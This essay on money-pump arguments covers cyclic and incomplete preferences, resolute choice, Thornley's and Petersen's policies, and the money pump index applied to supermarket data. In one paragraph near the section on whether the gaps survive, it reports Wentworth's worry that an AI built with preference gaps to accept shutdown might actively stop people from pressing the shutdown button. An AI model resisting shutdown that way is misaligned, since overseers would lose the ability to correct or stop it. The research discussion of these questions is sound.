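Dougherty also notices a way to limit the total loss. If the agent could name its own price and halve it each cycle, it would pay $1, then 50 cents, then 25 cents, and so on, and its total loss would stay below $2 however long the trading went on. To rule this out, he has the seller hold the agent to its original price.

### Choosing a plan

A sophisticated agent loses money to the persistent exploiter because it predicts that it won't keep refusing. Resolute choice, which the philosopher Edward McClennen proposed as an alternative, means adopting a plan at the start and keeping to it. A resolute agent can plan to refuse every offer and then do so, which means it loses nothing in any of these pumps.

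To adopt a plan, however, the agent has to choose between all the outcomes at once, and its preferences only compare them in pairs. Davidson and colleagues had objected that whichever job Mr. S. took, he would prefer another, and in a 2013 article Gustafsson built a version of the argument on this objection alone. In his version the agent makes a single choice between A, B and C, not a series of trades, so foresight and planning cannot help.

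Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, replies that preferences between pairs need not determine what an agent prefers when all three options are available. In an example he takes from the philosopher John Broome, Maurice would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, and would rather stay at home than visit Rome. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying at home would then look cowardly. If all three are possible, he can happily choose Rome, because going there seems cultured rather than cowardly. Levy thinks even an agent without reasons like Maurice's could treat the three-way choice differently from the choices between pairs, or pick at random. Piper, in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, also rejects the single-choice version.

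Rabinowicz makes a related distinction between benign cycles, where the agent can still judge some options worth choosing from the full set, and vicious cycles, where it cannot. A resolute agent with a benign cycle escapes the pump. One with a vicious cycle has no plan it can justify, but it may still keep its dissatisfaction small. In the running example, if the agent keeps A, it prefers C by only 1p. If it has C, it prefers B by 2p, and if it has B, it prefers A by 3p, so keeping A leaves it least dissatisfied.

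Carrying out the plan may be harder than choosing it. McClennen described resolute choice as cooperation between an agent's present self and its later selves, and *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* questions whether this is psychologically feasible. Rabinowicz regards resolute choice as a form of self-control, which varies between people and tends to weaken over longer periods. He suggests a compromise called wise choice, in which the agent considers only plans it expects to carry out. A wise agent that expects to refuse three times loses nothing to the persistent exploiter, while one that expects to give in behaves like a sophisticated agent and loses just under 6p.

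### Remembering past trades, or refusing them all

A less demanding policy is never to complete a money pump. The agent trades as usual but never pays to get back something it has already held, so it only needs to remember what it has held. If a myopic agent starts with A, it pays just under 1p for C and just under 2p for B, and then refuses to buy A. It has spent just under 3p and will never spend more on this cycle, however often the exploiter repeats the offers. If it had started with B, it would have spent just under 4p, and if it had started with C, just under 5p.

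The policy is less useful to a sophisticated agent in the upfront pump. Suppose the later offers are free. The agent refuses to pay for A because it already has A. At the second offer it still expects it would take C at the third, so it accepts B. It has saved its money but swapped A for B, a swap it would have paid nearly 3p to avoid. To keep A, it would have to refuse B and C as well, as a resolute agent would.

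An agent that refused all trades would avoid every loss of this kind, but it would also miss every ordinary bargain. If those bargains are worth £100 a year to it, refusing to trade costs it as much each year as almost 1,700 laps of the cycle.

An agent can even lose by refusing to trade. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz describe an earlier scheme of Rabinowicz's that offers the agent B for A, then C for B, and finally A with a small bonus for C. A refusal ends the series. If the bonus is less than 1p, the agent would refuse the last offer, since it prefers C to A with the bonus. It would therefore refuse the second offer, because it prefers B to C, and so it refuses the first, because it prefers A to B. Nobody has exploited the agent, but it keeps A without the bonus it could have had by accepting all three offers.

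### Whether past options may count

The pumps against sophisticated agents rely on a principle that Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability. Under this principle, what is rational at any point depends only on what the agent can still reach from there, not on earlier offers or plans made in response to them. A resolute agent violates it. At the last offer of the upfront pump, the agent can keep A or take C. It prefers C but refuses it because of its plan.

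Gustafsson objects that this is irrational, because the agent's preference for C already takes account of everything it cares about. He also considers other ways a plan might work. It might make the agent stop preferring C, but then the agent escapes only by giving up its cyclic preferences. Or it might make the agent unable to accept C, like Odysseus tied to the mast, but Gustafsson replies that the agent has then used an option that was not part of the original problem. Rabinowicz disagrees with this last point, at least where the agent remains free to deviate, because the agent still faces the same problem of deciding about each offer as it comes.

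Defenders of resolute choice answer that the agent has a good reason to refuse C. If it were going to accept C, it would have predicted this at the start and paid for A-minus, whereas a policy of refusing leaves it with A. Gustafsson responds that by the last offer the alternative to A is C, not A-minus, and that because the agent prefers C to A, the reason for adopting the plan no longer applies.

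The disagreement is therefore about whether to judge a choice by what it achieves from now on or by the policy it belongs to. *On Money-Pump Arguments*, an essay on a personal website, argues that separability fails for updateless agents, which settle on a policy from a standpoint before any of the offers and follow it without reconsidering at each step. The LessWrong post *a confusion about preference orderings* points out that the usual pump also assumes that past trades do not affect what the agent now wants. An agent with a memory might reasonably want different things after different histories. Maurice's feelings about staying at home depend on what else he could have done, and it is hard to see why an agent should never care about having paid for something it could have kept.

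One could describe the outcomes in more detail to allow for this. An agent might prefer A-minus to B in general, but prefer B to A-minus when it could have kept A. It would then refuse to pay in the upfront pump without acting against any preference. Gustafsson warns that if we can always redescribe outcomes in this way, no series of choices will count as irrational. He would treat two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other, and he denies that it is rational to care about the forgone A. But whether it is rational to care about this is the point in dispute, so his rule does not settle it.

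Rabinowicz holds that losing money over a series of choices doesn't prove an agent irrational, even if the agent foresaw the loss. He compares the agent to a married couple who share their property but make decisions separately. Suppose they own A, the wife prefers C to A and A to B, and the husband prefers B to C. An exploiter can sell C to the wife, then B to the husband, then A to the wife. The couple has paid to end up where it started, although neither spouse has cyclic preferences and each choice was sensible. Rabinowicz thinks an agent's successive decisions can be related in the same way, and that coordinating them better would be good but failing to do so isn't irrational. Gustafsson replies that a cyclic agent can't rely on itself to keep A because its preferences are cyclic, so the fault lies in the preferences even if the first payment was sensible.

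An agent that refuses to trade keeps its money, whether or not refusing is rational. To estimate how much a particular agent will lose, we need to know whether it remembers its past trades, whether it can keep to a plan, and how many useful trades it would turn down to be safe.

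## How much an agent with incomplete preferences can lose

An agent with a preference cycle loses money because it prefers each swap to keeping what it has. An agent with incomplete preferences may have no cycle, but it can still lose money through swaps it has no preference for or against. Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013) argue in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* that people have incomplete preferences all the time in ordinary life.

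### Swaps the agent may make but need not

Suppose an agent holds A and has a preferential gap between A and B. It prefers neither, and it also has no preference between B and A-minus, which is A less a small payment. An exploiter offers B for A, and then A-minus for B. The agent doesn't prefer what it gives up in either swap, so its preferences permit both. If it makes both, it has paid to get back what it started with. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested this pump in 1997.

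Gustafsson calls a pump like this non-forcing, because at some step the agent could refuse without going against its preferences. It could keep A at the start, or accept B and then keep that. If it keeps B, the exploiter has only swapped B for A, and may be worse off. Gustafsson therefore doesn't think this is a plausible way to exploit anyone.

How much the agent can lose depends on the width of the gap in its preferences. Let A be a violin and B a painting, and suppose the agent cannot compare them when the amounts of money that come with them differ by less than £10. If one comes with at least £10 more than the other, the agent prefers that one. Between two options with the same object, the agent always prefers the one with more money.

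The exploiter charges £9.99 to swap the violin for the painting, and another £9.99 to swap back. The two sides of each swap differ by only £9.99, so the agent may accept both. It then has the violin again and £19.98 less. Its exploitability per lap is therefore just under £20, which is twice the £10 difference at which the gap closes. If the gap closed at a penny, the agent would lose just under 2p per lap.

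The exploiter can repeat this if the agent compares each offer only with what it currently holds. Ten rounds cost such an agent £199.80, and the total can keep growing, as it can for an agent with cyclic preferences.

Because the swaps are optional, the loss also depends on how the agent makes the choices its preferences leave open. If the agent tosses a coin each time, an exploiter who keeps making offers will collect £9.99 from about half of them, an average of roughly £5 per offer. If the agent always keeps what it has, the exploiter will collect nothing.

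### Keeping what it has

The economist Michael Mandler studied this last habit, which he called status quo maintenance, in a 2005 article. An agent with this habit gives up what it holds only for something it strictly prefers. If its strict preferences are transitive, then after any number of swaps it must prefer what it holds to what it started with. It therefore cannot be pumped, even without memory or foresight.

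To an outside observer, the agent's choices look inconsistent. It keeps A-minus when offered B and keeps B when offered A, but it gladly swaps A-minus for A. If keeping one thing when offered another shows that the agent finds the first at least as good, its choices violate transitivity.

*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) cites Mandler for the distinction between an agent's psychological preferences, which are naturally incomplete, and its revealed preferences, which are its choices. Revealed preferences are complete because the agent always chooses something. Mandler showed that if an agent's psychological preferences are transitive but incomplete, its revealed preferences can be intransitive without exposing it to manipulation.

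However, the habit can make an agent miss out on gains. Suppose somebody offers the owner of the violin the painting plus £9.99 in exchange for it, and would then swap that for the violin plus £19.98. The owner doesn't prefer the painting plus £9.99 to the violin, so they turn down the first offer and never reach the second. They miss a gain of £19.98, which is as much as a forgetful agent can lose in one lap.

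### Remembering what it turned down

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on AI safety, has proposed a policy that leaves the agent freer to trade. Under this policy, the agent never chooses an option strictly worse than one it previously turned down. Giving something up in a swap counts as turning it down.

In the example, the agent may still pay £9.99 to swap the violin for the painting. But it has then turned down the violin with all its money, so it will not accept the violin with less money, and will swap back only if it gets the £9.99 back. It has not suffered a sure loss, because it does not prefer the violin it gave up to the painting with £9.99 less. The painting with £10 less would be strictly worse than the original violin, so the agent's payments always total less than £10.

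Thornley also claims that the policy never requires the agent to choose against a strict preference. He assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows in advance what it will be offered, and that it can predict its own later choices. Suppose, for contradiction, that the policy did require this. The agent has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The policy forbids B because the agent prefers A to B, but the agent also prefers B to C, so choosing C would go against its preference.

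By transitivity, the agent must also prefer A to C. So when it turned down A, both outcomes it could still reach were worse than A. Because it knew what the later choice would be, it would have taken A, so the situation never arises.

The same reasoning extends to longer series of offers. At the start, the agent can list every outcome it could reach and aim for one that is not worse than any other. There must be at least one if the list is finite and the agent's strict preferences are transitive. Everything the agent turns down on the way was also on the list, so it never turns down anything it prefers to that outcome, and the policy never forbids that outcome.

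If the agent can always refuse an offer and keep what it has, the policy works even without foresight. Suppose the agent's current holding is not worse than anything it has turned down, and it gets an unexpected offer. If it prefers the offer, it can accept. The offer can't be worse than something it turned down earlier, because by transitivity its current holding would then be worse than that thing too. If it doesn't prefer the offer, it can keep what it has. Either way, the policy allows the result, so surprise offers cannot pump the agent, though it may miss gains it could not foresee.

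Sami Petersen proves more general results in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). He calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences can never compel it to take a sure loss, and opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The agent with Mandler's habit is unexploitable but not opportunistic, since it can miss the £19.98.

Petersen proposes a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. The agent may pick any currently acceptable plan that was not strictly worse, at an earlier point, than another currently acceptable plan. The rule never requires the agent to choose against a preference. Petersen assumes only that the agent has no cycle containing a strict preference, which is weaker than assuming full transitivity.

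He shows that the rule makes both naive and sophisticated agents opportunistic. For naive agents in uncertain situations, he also assumes that the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. He finds cases where a sophisticated agent with gaps in its preferences still misses out if its rule ignores earlier options, so ordinary backward induction is not enough.

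### Agents with short memories

Both Thornley's policy and Petersen's rule require the agent to remember earlier options. Suppose it remembers only the last option it turned down. Add a third object, C, which the agent cannot compare with A or B when the sums attached differ by less than £10. The exploiter can now take the agent through a longer cycle of trades.

| Swap | Price | What the agent now holds | What it remembers turning down |
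|---|---|---|---|
| A for B | £9.99 | B, with £9.99 less | A |
| B for C | Free | C, with £9.99 less | B, with £9.99 less |
| C for A | £9.99 | A, with £19.98 less | C, with £9.99 less |

In the last swap, the agent accepts something strictly worse than the A it started with, because it has forgotten that it turned A down. The exploiter has to make the middle swap free, since the agent still remembers A at that point. If the trading continues, he can charge £9.99 for every other swap, which averages just under £15 per lap over many laps. An agent with no memory going back and forth between two objects would lose just under £20 per lap.

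The exploiter can do better by using a decoy. After selling the agent the painting, he offers to swap it for a pebble. The agent refuses, and the pebble replaces the violin in its memory. He can then sell the violin back to the agent for £9.99. By offering a pebble after each sale, he collects the full £19.98 per lap. If the agent remembers its last ten refusals, he needs ten pebbles to clear the violin from its memory.

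The agent can defend itself by remembering only some of the options it has turned down. If it has turned down both a violin and a pebble, it can safely forget the pebble, because anything worse than the pebble is also worse than the violin. In the £10 example, it needs to store only the largest sum it has turned down with the violin and the largest it has turned down with the painting. The memory it needs therefore grows with the number of kinds of thing it cannot compare, not with the number of offers. If it cannot store even that much, it can keep what it has whenever it lacks a preference, though it will miss some gains.

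### A pump that forces the agent to pay

Gustafsson thinks he can do better than a non-forcing pump. If an agent swaps A for B and then B for A-minus, he argues, the mistake can't be the second swap, because A is no longer available by then and the fact that the agent could have kept it is a sunk cost. The mistake must therefore be the first swap. Whether that swap is rational can't depend on what the agent will do later, so it is irrational even if the agent would go on to keep B.

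This leads Gustafsson to a rule of precaution. An agent should reject an option if it might lead to something worse than the alternative and cannot lead to anything better. The rule protects the agent from the simple pump, because the agent will now keep A at the start. But Gustafsson then uses the same rule to build a pump that forces the agent to pay.

The agent starts with the violin and gets up to four offers. Accepting any of them ends the series. The prices below are chosen to fit the £10 example.

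| Offer | If the agent accepts | If it refuses | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth: the painting for the violin and £9.98 | Painting, £9.98 less | Violin | Either |
| Third: the painting for the violin and £9.97 | Painting, £9.97 less | Violin, or painting with £9.98 less | Accept |
| Second: pay £19.96 to be left alone | Violin, £19.96 less | Painting, £9.97 less | Either |
| First: pay £19.95 to be left alone | Violin, £19.95 less | Violin with £19.96 less, or painting with £9.97 less | Accept |

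At the third offer, the agent sees that refusing might lead it to buy the painting for a penny more, and could not lead to anything it prefers. Precaution therefore requires it to accept. At the first offer, it sees that refusing might lead it to pay £19.96 instead of £19.95, and again could not lead to anything it prefers. It therefore pays £19.95 to keep a violin it could have kept for free.

The agent can lose just under £20 in this single encounter, the same amount a forgetful agent can lose per lap. If the gaps in the agent's preferences don't change as it gets poorer, Gustafsson can extend the scheme backwards until the agent pays a very large sum at the start.

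Thornley's policy also defeats this pump. An agent that has refused to buy the painting for £9.97 will not buy it for £9.98, and one that has refused to pay £19.95 to be left alone will not pay £19.96. If the agent knows it will act this way, it can see that refusing the first offer will leave it with either the violin for free or the painting for £9.97. Neither is worse than paying £19.95 for the violin, and the free violin is better, so it refuses.

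Gustafsson discusses a closely related approach, on which an agent sticks to its plan unless it prefers to deviate. He grants that this would block his argument for completeness if rationality required it, but he does not see why deviating would be irrational. The agent's only reason for not planning to buy the painting at £9.98 was that it could have had it for £9.97. At the fourth offer, that cheaper option is gone, and the agent has no preference between the painting at £9.98 and the violin.

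He may be right that deviating would not be irrational. But keeping to the plan wouldn't be irrational either, and the agent's loss depends on what it does. If it reliably follows its plan whenever its preferences leave a choice open, and knows that it will, it has nothing to guard against. Gustafsson considers an agent that is certain how it will break ties, and replies that his argument for precaution doesn't assume anything about what the agent expects. That reply depends on decision-tree separability, the principle that only the options still ahead can matter to a choice.

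Defenders of resolute choice reject the same principle, but an agent with gaps in its preferences can keep to its plan more easily than one with cyclic preferences. The agent with gaps never has to refuse something it prefers, so it needs no unusual self-control, only a consistent way to choose when it has no preference.

### Improvements left unmade

An agent with gaps in its preferences might be doing worse than it could, even if nobody can take money from it. John Wentworth and David Lorell argue this in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). They imagine themselves sharing a pizza. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John ranks anchovy below both and David ranks it above both. They swap one pizza for another only if both prefer the new one. As a pair, they therefore prefer pepperoni to mushroom and have a gap between anchovy and each of the others.

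John will veto any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David will veto any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. So the pair can never get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, although both would prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell suggest a contract in which each gives up one veto, with probabilities chosen so that the pair is as likely to end up with anchovy as before.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the pair will have mushroom and be offered anchovy, and a 40% chance that they will have anchovy and be offered pepperoni. John agrees never to veto the first swap, and David tosses a coin in advance to decide whether to give up his veto over the second. The first swap raises the chance of anchovy by 20 percentage points and the second lowers it by 20, so the net effect is to move 20 percentage points from mushroom to pepperoni, which both prefer.

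They claim that this works whenever an agent prefers one option to another and has gaps between each of them and a third. The agent in the £10 example fits, since it prefers the violin to the violin with £1 less and cannot compare either with the painting. They show that if no such pattern exists, a utility function can represent the agent's preferences. They conclude that agents with gaps will tend to complete their preferences, by making contracts or changing themselves.

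Wentworth and Lorell present the argument as a sketch and list several weak points. The two pizza eaters, John and David, ignore the future when they consider a swap but plan for it when they sign the contract. They also need to agree about which offers are likely. If they expected different offers, there might be no probabilities that both would accept.

A more basic objection is that the pair's problem comes from its rule for trading. It gives up what it has only for something it strictly prefers. This is Mandler's habit, which is known to miss gains. An agent that looks ahead could accept anchovy on the way to pepperoni without deciding how anchovy compares with the other two. Petersen shows that an agent following his rule never carries out a plan if it strictly prefers another that was available. If a contract would have improved the agent's prospects by its own standards, a plan with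 the same effects would have done so too.

When the offers are uncertain, we also need to know what counts as an improvement. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two boxes holds the violin and which holds the painting, and the right-hand box also contains £1. Whichever way the coin lands, the agent has no preference between the contents of the two boxes, because an extra £1 isn't enough to make it prefer either object to the other. But the right-hand box offers the same chance of each object as the left-hand box, plus £1.

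Statewise Maximality permits the agent to take the left-hand box, because it is certain not to get anything it likes less than what is in the other box. Stochastic Dominance requires it to prefer the right-hand box. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson 2025) defends the second principle. If this principle is correct, an agent with gaps in its preferences should also want to move 20 percentage points of probability from mushroom to pepperoni, and should choose its plan accordingly. It could do so and still have no preference between anchovy and the other toppings.

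Preference gaps can also conflict with other axioms. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* proves that when an agent has gaps across a rich enough range of outcomes, the independence axiom conflicts with the principle that an agent should prefer one gamble to another only if it prefers some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. The paper accepts gaps and rejects independence, so its agents depart from expected utility theory by violating independence as well as completeness.

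### Whether the gaps survive

Another objection to Thornley's policy is that an agent following it will come to behave as if its preferences were complete. In the £10 example, the owner of the painting may at first accept or refuse the violin at any price between paying £9.99 and receiving £9.99, a range of about £20. If they got the painting in a free swap for the violin, they will refuse to pay anything to swap back but may still accept or refuse if they receive less than £10, so the policy has removed half of the range.

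If they had paid £9.99 for the painting, almost none of the range would be left, because they would refuse to swap back for less than £9.99 and would insist on swapping for £10 or more. An observer would conclude that they value the painting at nearly £10 more than the violin, and would predict their next choice between the two correctly in almost every case.

Whether an agent following the policy prefers the painting (B) to A-minus depends on what we mean by a preference. If a preference is just a reliable choice, then resolving always to choose B over A-minus is the same as coming to prefer B. If a preference also involves taking any opportunity to make B more likely and A-minus less likely, then the agent need not prefer B, because it can follow the policy without doing that.

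Petersen calls this worry trammelling, and answers that we should look at what the agent was free to do at the start. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, which are equally far away in different directions. Once the mule starts towards the hay, we can predict that it will end up there, but this does not show that it preferred the hay, since it could just as well have set off towards the water.

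In a comment on the post, Wentworth objects that this only moves the completion to the first moment, when the agent picks a plan. From then on, the agent acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. He has in mind Thornley's proposal to use gaps to build AI systems that don't resist being shut down, which researchers have since begun to test by training. Wentworth thinks that if such a system picked a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button, it might actively stop people from pressing it.

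Petersen also considers agents that meet options they had not thought of. If the later choices involve no new outcomes, the agent remains as free as it was at the start. If new outcomes appear, some gaps in its preferences may close, but he proves a limit on how many. He groups the outcomes so that the agent can compare any two from the same group but no two from different groups. The agent's choice then stays open between at least as many outcomes as there are groups.

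This limit doesn't apply to the £10 example, because we cannot sort its outcomes into such groups. The agent can compare the violin with the violin minus £20, and the violin minus £20 with the painting, but it cannot compare the violin with the painting. So we cannot use the theorem to work out how much of the original £20 range will remain after a long history of trades. In any case, the policy closes a gap only in response to actual choices, so an agent that has never had the chance to swap its violin for a painting still has the whole range.

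### Gaps that come from limited precision

Some gaps exist because comparing options takes effort. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) lists lack of time and the need for too much computation among the reasons a comparison may remain unresolved. Any agent that represents values with finite precision will have some small gaps of this kind, because it cannot register differences below a certain size.

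Suppose an agent can value objects only to within 50p, and has no preference between two of them if the sums of money attached to them differ by less than that. If it is forgetful, it can lose just under £1 per lap. If it follows Thornley's policy, it avoids sure loss but may still pick the worse object. If the true difference in value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 50p, the average difference is 25p. An agent that chooses by tossing a coin picks the worse object half the time, so it loses 12.5p per choice on average.

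More precise values would save the agent that 12.5p, but working them out might not be worth the effort. If it costs £2 in time and computation, the agent must face the same choice more than 16 times to come out ahead.

A defender of coherence can reply that the dominance argument still holds when the loss is small. A version of the agent with finer preferences would do better by the agent's own standards, even though no real agent can be perfectly precise. This is true if the finer preferences are free. But if they cost £2, the agent that faces the choice twice does better by keeping the gap in its preferences.

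The reply also assumes that the agent would find a more accurate valuation by thinking harder. That is plausible if it has merely rounded its values to the nearest pound. But some gaps in its preferences might remain however long it thought, because nothing it cares about settles how the value of a violin compares with that of a painting. In that case, the £2 would buy it only an arbitrary ranking.

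## Measuring exploitability from a record of choices

The calculations so far start from the prices an agent would pay for each swap. We rarely know those prices for a real agent, but we may have a record of what it chose and what else it could have chosen. Economists estimate exploitability from such records. They mostly study shoppers, because records of purchases usually include prices.

### Finding a cycle in a list of purchases

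Suppose a shopper pays $11 for a basket of goods on a day when a different basket would have cost $8. The shopper could have taken the second basket and kept $3, so they presumably prefer the first. Economists call this a revealed preference because they infer it from what the shopper did. The preference is strict if the other basket was cheaper. If both had cost the same, we could infer only that the shopper likes the chosen basket at least as much as the other.

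*Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) gives an example with three purchases. The table shows what each basket would have cost on each day, with the shopper's actual purchases in bold.

| | Basket 1 | Basket 2 | Basket 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | **$11** | $8 | $15 |
| Day 2 | $7 | **$9** | $8 |
| Day 3 | $12 | $13 | **$15** |

On day 1, the shopper reveals a preference for basket 1 over basket 2, but nothing about basket 3, which cost more than they spent. On day 2 they reveal a preference for basket 2 over the other two, and on day 3 for basket 3 over the other two. These preferences contain three cycles. Baskets 1 and 2 each beat the other, and so do baskets 2 and 3. In the third cycle, 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1.

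The standard test for such cycles is the generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. A record violates GARP if it contains a chain of revealed preferences that leads back to where it started and includes at least one strict preference. A record satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function explains every purchase in it, meaning that the shopper never passed up a basket they valued more and could have bought for the same money. Economists have run the test on psychiatric patients, children and capuchin monkeys, and researchers have since run it on language models.

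### From a cycle to a sum of money

On day 1, Kader's shopper paid $3 more for basket 1 than basket 2 would have cost, so they would apparently pay at least $3 to swap basket 2 for basket 1. On day 2 they paid $2 more for basket 2 than basket 1 would have cost, so they would apparently pay at least $2 to swap back. An exploiter who sold them both swaps would make $5. The shopper spent $20 over the two days, so the exploiter could take 25% of their spending.

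That percentage is the money pump index of the cycle, which Echenique, Lee and Shum proposed in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (2011). For a cycle of n purchases, the formula is:

MPI = [p₁·(x₁ − x₂) + p₂·(x₂ − x₃) + … + pₙ·(xₙ − x₁)] ÷ [p₁·x₁ + p₂·x₂ + … + pₙ·xₙ]

Here x₁ to xₙ are the baskets, p₁ to pₙ are the price lists at which the shopper bought them, and p₁·x₂ is what basket 2 would have cost at the first list's prices. The numerator adds up how much more the shopper paid each day than the next basket in the cycle would have cost at that day's prices. The denominator is the shopper's total spending in the cycle.

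The cycle between baskets 2 and 3 gives the exploiter $1 and $2, a total of $3 out of $24, or 12.5%. The cycle through all three gives $3, $1 and $3, a total of $7 out of $35, or 20%. To get a single figure for the shopper, Echenique and colleagues take the mean or the median over all the cycles. Here the mean is about 19.2% and the median is 20%.

We can also think of the exploiter as a middleman who buys basket 2 on day 1 for $8 and basket 1 on day 2 for $7, and sells the shopper basket 1 on day 1 for $11 and basket 2 on day 2 for $9. The shopper pays no more than the shop would have charged. The exploiter's $5 profit is what the shopper could have saved by buying the same two baskets in the opposite order. The exploiter must already have a basket 1 in stock on day 1 and must know what the shopper is going to buy. Echenique and colleagues call their exploiter "a fictional character" and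 take no position on whether real ones exist.

An older measure is the efficiency index that the economist Sidney Afriat proposed in 1967. It gives the shopper a margin of error. With a 10% margin, for example, we infer that the shopper prefers the basket they bought to another only if the other cost no more than 90% of what they spent. Afriat's index is the highest such percentage at which the record has no violations, so a perfectly consistent shopper scores 100%. Kader's shopper scores about 78%, because the cycle between baskets 1 and 2 disappears once we stop counting the day 2 choice, when the shopper spent $9 and the alternative cost $7.

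Afriat's index depends on the weakest preference in each cycle, whereas the money pump index adds up the amounts from all of them, so the two can differ greatly. In an example adapted from Echenique and colleagues with round numbers, a buyer spends $10, $10 and then $100. The next basket in the cycle cost the same as the one bought on the first two occasions, but only $1 on the third. An exploiter could take $99 of the $120. But allowing even the smallest margin of error removes the first two preferences and breaks the cycle, so Afriat's index is 100%.

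### Too many cycles to check

Checking whether a record violates GARP is quick, even if the record is long. Finding the mean of the money pump index is much harder, because the number of possible cycles grows so fast with the number of purchases. Echenique and colleagues calculate that 26 purchases give about 4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles, so they checked only cycles of two, three or four purchases.

Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues (2013) showed in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations: a Comment* that computing the exact mean or median index is NP-hard. A fast method is unlikely to exist, because it would also solve a huge class of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The researchers suggested reporting the largest and smallest index of any cycle instead, since a computer can find those efficiently.

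Kader estimates the mean by sampling. The method puts the purchases in a random order and turns every unbroken stretch of that order into a cycle by joining its last purchase to its first. It also adds every pair of purchases that are not next to each other. One ordering of 26 purchases yields 625 cycles, which a computer can check very quickly. Drawing at random from all possible cycles would work poorly because only a tiny proportion of them violate GARP, and drawing only from those that do would normally require counting them first.

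This method picks up short cycles more often than long ones, but Kader can correct for that because the exact frequencies are known. The three purchases in the example can be ordered in six ways. Each pair appears in all six orderings and the cycle from 1 to 2 to 3 appears in only three, so each pair gets a weight of one sixth and the longer cycle one third. Averaging over all six orderings with these weights gives exactly 19.2%. For a longer record, a random sample of orderings gives an estimate that approaches the true mean as the sample grows.

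Kader's method works in practice because real shoppers' inconsistencies mostly show up in pairs of purchases. If a shopper's only inconsistencies were in cycles of ten purchases, the sample would almost certainly miss them, because a particular cycle of that length appears in only about one in 110 billion orderings of 26 purchases. The method therefore doesn't contradict the proof that the problem is hard.

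### How inconsistent are grocery shoppers?

Echenique and colleagues applied their index to the food purchases of 494 households at four supermarkets in a large city in the American Midwest, between June 1991 and June 1993. They grouped the 104 weeks into 26 periods of four weeks, so that stocking up in one week and running down supplies in the next would not look like a change of preference. (Kader describes the data as covering 26 weeks, which seems to be a slip.)

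Of the 494 households, 396 violated GARP. Kader estimates their mean index at 6.1%, with a range from 0.5% to 28%, and half of these households score between 3.5% and 8%. Checking only the short cycles, as the original study did, gives almost the same average. Echenique and colleagues calculate that 6% is about $12.80 of the average household's monthly food spending of $213. They also found that poorer, older, less educated and smaller households tended to have higher scores.

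The index is an average over the cycles that violate GARP, so it measures how costly a typical inconsistency is and ignores how many there are. These percentages are therefore not the share of a household's food budget that an exploiter could take. A typical household had two or three inconsistent pairs of periods out of a possible 325. If a household spent $426 over the two periods in a pair, an exploiter could take about $26 from that pair. Two separate pairs would yield about $51, less than 1% of the roughly $5,500 that the household spent on food in two years.

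### What "close to rational" means here

Even the 6% may not reflect any real inconsistency. Echenique and colleagues knew the shelf prices but not always what people paid, because some shoppers used coupons. They tested whether the resulting price errors could make a perfectly consistent household look as inconsistent as these did, and they could not rule this out for any of the violations they observed. Even when they assumed errors a fifth as large, they could rule it out for only about 5% of the violations.

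This does not establish that the households were consistent. The test uses an upper limit on the inconsistency that errors could produce, so it tends to count households as consistent in doubtful cases, as Echenique and colleagues acknowledge. It also assumes that an extra dollar was worth the same to a household in every period.

Changes in taste are another possible explanation. A person who loves ice cream in July and doesn't want it in January may violate GARP without having cyclic preferences at any one time. Echenique and colleagues looked for this by comparing ice cream with all other food. If tastes changed with the seasons, inconsistencies between summer and winter should be more costly than those between winter and spring. But the index was 1.5% for summer and winter, lower than the 2.2% for winter and spring. They note, however, that shops tend to cut prices when demand for a product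 peaks, which could hide a seasonal change in taste.

The data also describe households, which may contain several shoppers. Rabinowicz's married couple could be money-pumped although neither spouse had cyclic preferences, and a supermarket record would not show whether purchases came from such a couple or from one person with inconsistent preferences.

A good score can also be misleading. Echenique and colleagues simulated shoppers who spent each household's actual budgets at random. On average, only three or four of the 494 random shoppers violated GARP, about a hundredth of the number of real households that did. Passing the test on these budgets is therefore very weak evidence that a shopper is pursuing anything. One likely reason so few random shoppers failed is that spending at random over hundreds of products resembles always spending the same share on each, and a shopper who always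 does that is maximising a utility function.

GARP tests for a consistent ranking of baskets, which is much less than expected utility theory requires. Suppose a ticket that pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads costs 60 cents, and a ticket that pays $1 if it lands tails costs 30 cents. Someone buys four heads tickets and two tails tickets for $3. They could have had the same chances of the same payouts for $2.40 by buying two heads tickets and four tails tickets. But a person who simply prefers to win on heads could make choices like this repeatedly without violating GARP.

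Echenique, Imai and Saito (2018), in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, found that this gap is large in practice. They reanalysed three experiments on choices under risk, each with more than a thousand participants. Many participants had an Afriat index close to 100% but were far from maximising expected utility. The three authors argue that Afriat's index is the wrong tool for detecting this because it works by shrinking the shopper's budget. Expected utility theory constrains how a person responds to the relative prices of the different tickets, and shrinking the budget leaves those prices unchanged.

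### The total money pump

The money pump index describes a typical cycle. A different measure, which Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026) call the total money pump in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, gives the amount an exploiter could take from the whole record. The exploiter supplies every basket in the record on the day the buyer wants it, but buys those baskets in whatever order is cheapest. The total money pump is the difference between what the buyer pays and what the exploiter pays.

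For Kader's shopper, the cheapest order is to buy basket 2 on day 1, basket 3 on day 2 and basket 1 on day 3. This costs $28, and the shopper pays $35, so the exploiter can collect $7 in total. This is less than the sum of the amounts from the three cycles, because the cycles overlap and the exploiter can't collect on all of them.

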